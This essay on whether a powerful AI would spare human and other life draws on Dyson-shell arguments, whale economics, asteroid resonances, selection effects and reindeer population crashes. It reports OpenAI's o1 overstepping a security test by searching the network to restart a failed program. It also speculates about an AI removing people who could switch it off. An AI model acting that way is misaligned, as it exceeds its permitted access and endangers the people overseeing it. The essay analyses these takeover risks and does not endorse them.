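If there were several powerful machines, one that turned on people might lose the others' trust. That would be a real disadvantage if the others saw the attack as a sign that it would betray them too, but they might not. Few people refuse to do business with a butcher because of how he treats pigs. Machines could keep their agreements with one another without protecting humans or other animals.

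### A little sunlight

Some optimists think a machine with the whole solar system at its disposal would have no need for the Earth. The Earth catches very little of the Sun's light. To find the fraction, we divide the area of the Earth's disc by the area of a sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance:

π*R*² / 4π*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10,

where *R* is the Earth's radius, about 6,400 km, and *d* is its distance from the Sun, about 150 million km. This is less than one part in two billion.

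In his MIRI essay, Yudkowsky replies that the same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, but Arnault would give you $77 only if he wanted to, however easily he could afford it. Similarly, a machine that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson shell) would have slightly less energy for everything else if it left a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. It would have no reason to accept even that small loss unless it cared about or needed something on Earth.

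Yudkowsky adds that if a machine did care about us, it could support us even if the solar system were small. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing their food takes much more energy, but there would still be plenty of sunlight.

This is a good answer to the claim that we are safe simply because the Sun is big. Yudkowsky says he means it only as that, and it doesn't show that a machine would care nothing about life. If the machine cared even slightly, it would matter a great deal how little sunlight it had to give up. Suppose it valued a living Earth at a millionth of what it could get from all the Sun's energy. A living Earth would then be worth about 2,200 times as much to it as the sunlight it lost by leaving the gap.

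A machine that spared the Earth would give up material as well as sunlight. The Earth has only about 0.2 percent of the mass of all the planets, but about half the mass of the four rocky ones, so a machine that needed rock and metal would give up much more than one that needed only light. The Earth is also where the machine would start, and where all the factories and power stations are, so using its resources first might help the machine reach everything else sooner.

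Yudkowsky's reply also assumes that some machine will want all the sunlight it can get. A machine content with a few gigawatts wouldn't need to surround the Sun. He argues that companies won't stop at machines like that, because machines that try harder can solve harder problems and earn more money. His example is OpenAI's o1 model, which was supposed to break into a computer program during a security test. The program failed to start, so o1 searched the network, found a way to start it, and made it output the secret text that counted as success. Yudkowsky also suggests that even a lazy machine might build a hard-working one to serve it.

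The example shows that a model can be very persistent, but a persistent agent can still have a limited goal. A plumber may try everything to fix a leak and go home once it is fixed. Companies have a reason to build machines that never give up on a task, but that doesn't mean they will build machines with unlimited goals.

### What people have done to other species

Humans are far more powerful than other species, so our record gives some idea of how a capable agent treats weaker living things. People have hunted some species to extinction and wiped out others as a side effect of clearing land for farms. They have also wiped out species by accident, such as when rats escaped from ships and ate the eggs of island birds. But people have never come close to destroying all life, and they depend on other living things for food.

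Many of these extinctions were probably irrational mistakes that a more intelligent species would have avoided. But the mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that killing off a species can be the most profitable choice for its owner.

Suppose a company owns a population of whales. It could kill them all now and sell them for 100, or it could take only each year's growth, which is worth 3, and keep doing so forever. If the company discounts the future at 10 percent a year, the yearly catches are worth

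3/1.1 + 3/1.1² + 3/1.1³ + … = 3/0.10 = 30

today. It makes more money by killing all the whales. It could then invest the 100 at 10 percent and earn 10 a year instead of 3.

This only works for species that multiply more slowly than money invested elsewhere, which is more likely for slow breeders like whales. Catching the last few also has to be profitable, and they may survive because finding them costs too much.

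Greater patience protects the whales only if the owner can't earn much more elsewhere. At a discount rate of 1 percent, the yearly catches are worth 300, so a company with no better investment should keep the whales. If other investments pay 10 percent, even a very patient owner will end up richer by selling the whales and investing the money. Similarly, a machine that could double its computing power every year would have far more to gain from using a forest's resources than from leaving it alone, however patient it was.

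In the tragedy of the commons, unlike in Clark's result, people ruin something they share because none of them benefits enough from holding back. Suppose ten fishing captains share a stock of fish that grows by 20 percent a year, while other investments pay 10 percent. A single owner would let the stock grow. But if one captain leaves $1 worth of fish in the sea, it becomes $1.20 worth next year, and he can expect to catch only a tenth of that, or 12 cents. He does better to catch the fish now, and so do the other nine, so they destroy the stock and all end up poorer.

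The captains can solve their problem by agreeing to a quota and enforcing it, and more intelligent captains might find it easier to agree. The whale company has no problem to solve, because it has no competitors, has made no mistake, and gets what it wants by killing the whales.

Several competing AIs might all prefer a living planet but destroy it anyway, because any AI that held back would leave more for its rivals. A single AI in control of the Earth would not face this competition, but like the whale company, it might gain more by destroying what it owned than by preserving it.

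People haven't always treated animals as investments. A worldwide ban on commercial whaling took effect in 1986, although a few countries continued to hunt. One reason for the ban was that whales had become scarce, which might also concern a company that wanted to keep hunting them. But many people supported it because they cared about whales.

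## Asteroids and stable orbits

If sharing the Earth with living things would be stable for a capable machine, we might expect the machine to end up doing so. But the solar system has many stable orbits, and some asteroids still collide with planets. A machine that destroyed living things when it could have coexisted with them might seem to resemble one of those asteroids.

An optimist can reply that nearly everything we see in the solar system moves in a stable orbit, and infer that minds will settle into stable arrangements too. Morris expresses a similar hope when she writes that some intelligences have given up dominance for equilibrium and stability. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the case without the orbit analogy, claiming that powerful agents with conflicting goals overwhelmingly end up helping, avoiding or ignoring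 one another.

A sceptic can draw the opposite lesson. Asteroids still hit planets even though stable orbits exist, so having a stable option available doesn't guarantee a stable outcome.

### How Jupiter clears the gaps

Most asteroids circle the Sun in a belt between Mars and Jupiter, two to four times as far from the Sun as Earth is. In the 1860s, the American astronomer Daniel Kirkwood noticed that very few of them have orbits of certain sizes. These Kirkwood gaps occur where an asteroid's year would be a simple fraction of Jupiter's. In the gap at 2.5 times Earth's distance, for example, an asteroid would go around the Sun three times while Jupiter went around once.

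Astronomers call this a resonance. Jupiter's pull on the asteroid follows a repeating pattern, so small tugs add up, much as well-timed pushes make a swing go higher. But a single resonance wouldn't clear a gap, because it would only make the orbit vary within narrow limits, as Murray and Holman explain in *The role of chaotic resonances in the solar system*. The three-to-one resonance is really several weak resonances very close together. They disturb one another, so the tugs in one cycle become unrelated to those in the next, and the shape of the orbit changes at random. Within about a million years, the orbit usually becomes so elongated that it crosses a planet's path.

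Murray and Holman compare the asteroid to a gambler in a casino. The asteroid and Jupiter exchange angular momentum, a measure of orbital motion, and the asteroid has very little of it. Even in a fair game, the player with fewer chips is more likely to go broke. If a gambler with 10 chips bets one chip at a time on fair coin tosses against a house with 990, and they play until one runs out, the gambler loses everything 99 percent of the time.

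Some resonances have the opposite effect. In *Regular and Chaotic Dynamics in the Mean-Motion Resonances*, Nesvorný, Ferraz-Mello and colleagues describe asteroids called the Hildas, which orbit the Sun three times for every two orbits of Jupiter. This timing protects them because whenever Jupiter passes, they are in the part of their orbit near the Sun, which keeps them far from Jupiter. A small body can therefore last for billions of years beside a much larger one, but only if their orbits are suitably arranged.

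In *Dynamical erosion of the asteroid belt and implications for large impacts*, Minton and Malhotra (2009) simulated what happens to asteroids that leave the belt and head inwards. They followed 17,408 asteroids for up to 200 million years. Of these, 13,862 left the solar system or came close to a giant planet, which usually throws such bodies out. Another 3,111 fell into the Sun, and 166 hit one of the four rocky planets, including 56 that hit the Earth. Only 269 were still in orbit at the end.

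### Counting only the survivors

The solar system is orderly partly because of a selection effect. In a hypothetical system of 1,000 bodies, 300 start in stable orbits and 700 in unstable ones. Half of the remaining unstable bodies disappear every million years.

| Millions of years | Stable bodies | Unstable bodies | Share of survivors that are stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| 1 | 300 | 350 | 46% |
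| 3 | 300 | about 88 | 77% |
| 5 | 300 | about 22 | 93% |
| 10 | 300 | fewer than 1 | over 99% |

The share of bodies in stable orbits rises only because the unstable bodies are gone. No body in this example moves from an unstable orbit to a stable one, though someone who saw only the last row might conclude that bodies tend to move into stable orbits.

The real belt doesn't have such a clear division between stable and unstable orbits. Minton and Malhotra found that the most unstable zones empty within about a million years, after which losses slow but don't stop. They estimate that the belt had 64 percent more large asteroids than it has now 10 million years after it took its present form, and 28 percent more after 200 million years. Since then, it has lost them about 25 times more slowly on average than in the previous 190 million years. An asteroid's long survival is therefore good evidence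 that its orbit is fairly stable, but it isn't proof, since some asteroids left after hundreds of millions of years. A long peace between people and machines would likewise be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that the peace will last.

New asteroids also keep entering the unstable zones. Collisions produce fragments, which sunlight heats unevenly, and the fragments get a tiny push as they radiate that heat away. According to *NEOMOD* (2023), a model of the asteroids and comets that pass near the Earth, this effect can move an asteroid 1 km wide towards a resonance by up to about 30 meters a year, or 0.0002 times the Earth's distance from the Sun every million years. Fernández (2025), in *The depletion of the asteroid belt and the impact history of the Earth*, estimates that the belt, leaving out its three largest primordial bodies, still loses almost 0.01 percent of its mass every million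 years, mostly as dust.

More than four billion years of selection for stable orbits haven't made the Earth safe from asteroids. Only 66 million years ago, an asteroid about 10 km wide struck what is now Mexico, in an impact that scientists associate with the extinction of the dinosaurs.

### Selection and foresight

Selection produces a stable population by removing failures after they happen, so it needs many bodies or many attempts. If a single powerful AI on a single planet failed, there might be no second attempt.

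If the inhabitants of each of 1,000 planets built a powerful AI, and only 300 of these AIs spared living things, a traveler who later visited every planet that still had life would find machines and living things coexisting on all of them. The traveler might conclude that intelligence leads to peace, even though the inhabitants of a typical planet had a 70 percent chance of being wiped out when they built their AI.

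The same bias can affect the claim that powerful agents usually reach a peaceful arrangement. Most neighboring countries today leave each other alone most of the time, but today's countries don't include those that their neighbors conquered. A fair test of the claim would have to count those countries too.

Selection can still help before anyone gives a machine much power, because developers can discard versions that behave badly in tests. Competition may similarly remove agents that waste resources through incoherence.

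The sceptical use of the comparison also has a weakness, because an asteroid has no goals and so can't be irrational. Unlike an intelligent agent, it also can't predict a collision and steer to avoid it. In 2022, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, to test a way of protecting the Earth. Asteroid impacts therefore give us no reason to think that a capable machine would blunder into a disaster that conflicted with its goals.

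However, foresight helps an agent reach a stable arrangement only if the agent wants to be in one. In 2017, NASA destroyed its Cassini probe by steering it into Saturn, because the probe might otherwise have hit and contaminated one of Saturn's moons. The engineers understood orbits, but they cared more about protecting the moons than about keeping the probe in orbit. A machine could likewise understand how to coexist with living things and still prefer to use their land.

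### Stable for whom?

An arrangement that is stable for a machine need not include humans. When an asteroid leaves a Kirkwood gap, Jupiter's orbit hardly changes, because Jupiter is so much heavier. The gap is at least as stable empty as it was when asteroids filled it. A lifeless world can also be very stable, as the Moon's long history shows.

An agent might value stability because it makes planning easier. People can disrupt its plans by going on strike, starting wars or changing their minds about which machines to switch off. Such an agent might decide that a world without people would be the most predictable and try to remove them, unless doing so would be too dangerous or deprive it of something it needed.

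The Effective Altruism Forum post counts indifference among the outcomes that avoid catastrophe. That is reasonable when two agents rarely get in each other's way, or when each is strong enough that the other has to be careful. But a powerful machine indifferent to living things could destroy them as a side effect, much as Jupiter's gravity clears out asteroids.

### The reindeer of St. Matthew Island

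Animals are a closer comparison than asteroids, because they want things and act to get them. In 1944, the U.S. Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St. Matthew Island, Alaska, which had plenty of lichen and no wolves. The herd grew to about 1,350 by 1957 and 6,000 by 1963, an average increase of 32 percent a year, according to a 1968 paper by the biologist David Klein, reproduced in Lee (2023), *Note to File*. When Klein returned in 1966, he found 42 reindeer, nearly all of them female. By the 1980s there were none, according to the Geophysical Institute's *When Reindeer Paradise Turned to Purgatory*.

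Klein concluded that the herd had outgrown its food supply. Between 1957 and 1963, the average weight of adult females fell by 38 percent and that of adult males by 43 percent. Lichen had almost disappeared from their winter diet. A winter of extreme snow followed, and nearly the whole herd starved. Klein found no fat in the marrow of the bones he examined.

In *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited*, Miller, Barry and Calvert blame the weather. They argue that a food shortage alone would have caused a decline over several years, not the loss of 99 percent of the herd in one winter. They also found an error in Klein's evidence that the herd had been breeding less successfully. He reported a fall from 75 calves per 100 cows in 1957 to 60 in 1963, but the 1957 figure seems to come from a small, biased sample, and the better estimate for that year is also about 60. The reindeer had lost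 weight, but they still weighed about as much as reindeer on the mainland.

Klein later studied that winter's weather with other scientists. The Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer* reports their conclusion that storms cut the animals off from food that was already depleted. This account seems the most plausible because it explains both the sudden crash and the condition of the lichen. Miller and colleagues themselves accept that heavy grazing was already limiting the herd's future, or soon would have been.

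The island could presumably have supported a smaller herd for much longer, but the reindeer didn't settle at a stable number. They couldn't foresee what 6,000 of them would do to the lichen, and like the fishing captains who shared a stock, each had little to gain by eating less. People could have foreseen the problem and kept the herd small by hunting, but they are known to have killed only 105 animals before the crash.

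If Miller and colleagues are right about the weather, even a smaller herd might have starved that winter. A population that is in balance with its food supply in most years can still die in an extreme one, so an agent that wanted to preserve a living world would also have to plan for rare events.

Predators can also destroy their own food supply. Klein's *The Introduction, Increase, and Demise of Wolves on Coronation Island, Alaska* describes two pairs of wolves released among the island's deer in 1960. The wolves increased to 13 in four years and killed so many deer that by 1968 only one wolf was left. Some deer survived in rough country and thick cover.

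These animals suffered because they used up what they needed, so their example is less relevant to a machine that no longer depends on living things.

### When selection favors extinction

Selection doesn't always preserve stable arrangements. Theoretical biologists have built models in which natural selection drives a population to extinction, a process they call evolutionary suicide. It can happen because selection favors individuals that do better than their rivals, even if the population as a whole does worse.

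In a simplified example with invented figures, a field contains plants that live for one year. Each plant leaves 4 surviving offspring, minus 1 for every unit of height, because growing a taller stem takes energy. A plant one unit taller than its neighbors also takes some of their light, which gives it 2 extra offspring.

If every plant has a height of 2, each leaves 2 offspring. A plant with a height of 3 among them would leave 3, so taller plants spread. But once they all reach a height of 3, none of them gets extra light and each leaves only 1 offspring, just enough to replace itself. A plant with a height of 4 would then leave 2, so the plants keep getting taller. When they all reach a height of 4, they leave no offspring and the population dies out.

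In a real field, the plants would become sparser as they left fewer offspring. They would then shade one another less, which might remove the advantage of being tall in time to save them. Extinction is more likely if the population collapses suddenly, for example because the plants are too far apart for insects to pollinate them.

If there were many separate fields, seeds from those where the plants had stayed short could spread to the empty ones, and most fields might eventually contain short plants again. If there is only one field, or one Earth, no replacements can come from elsewhere.
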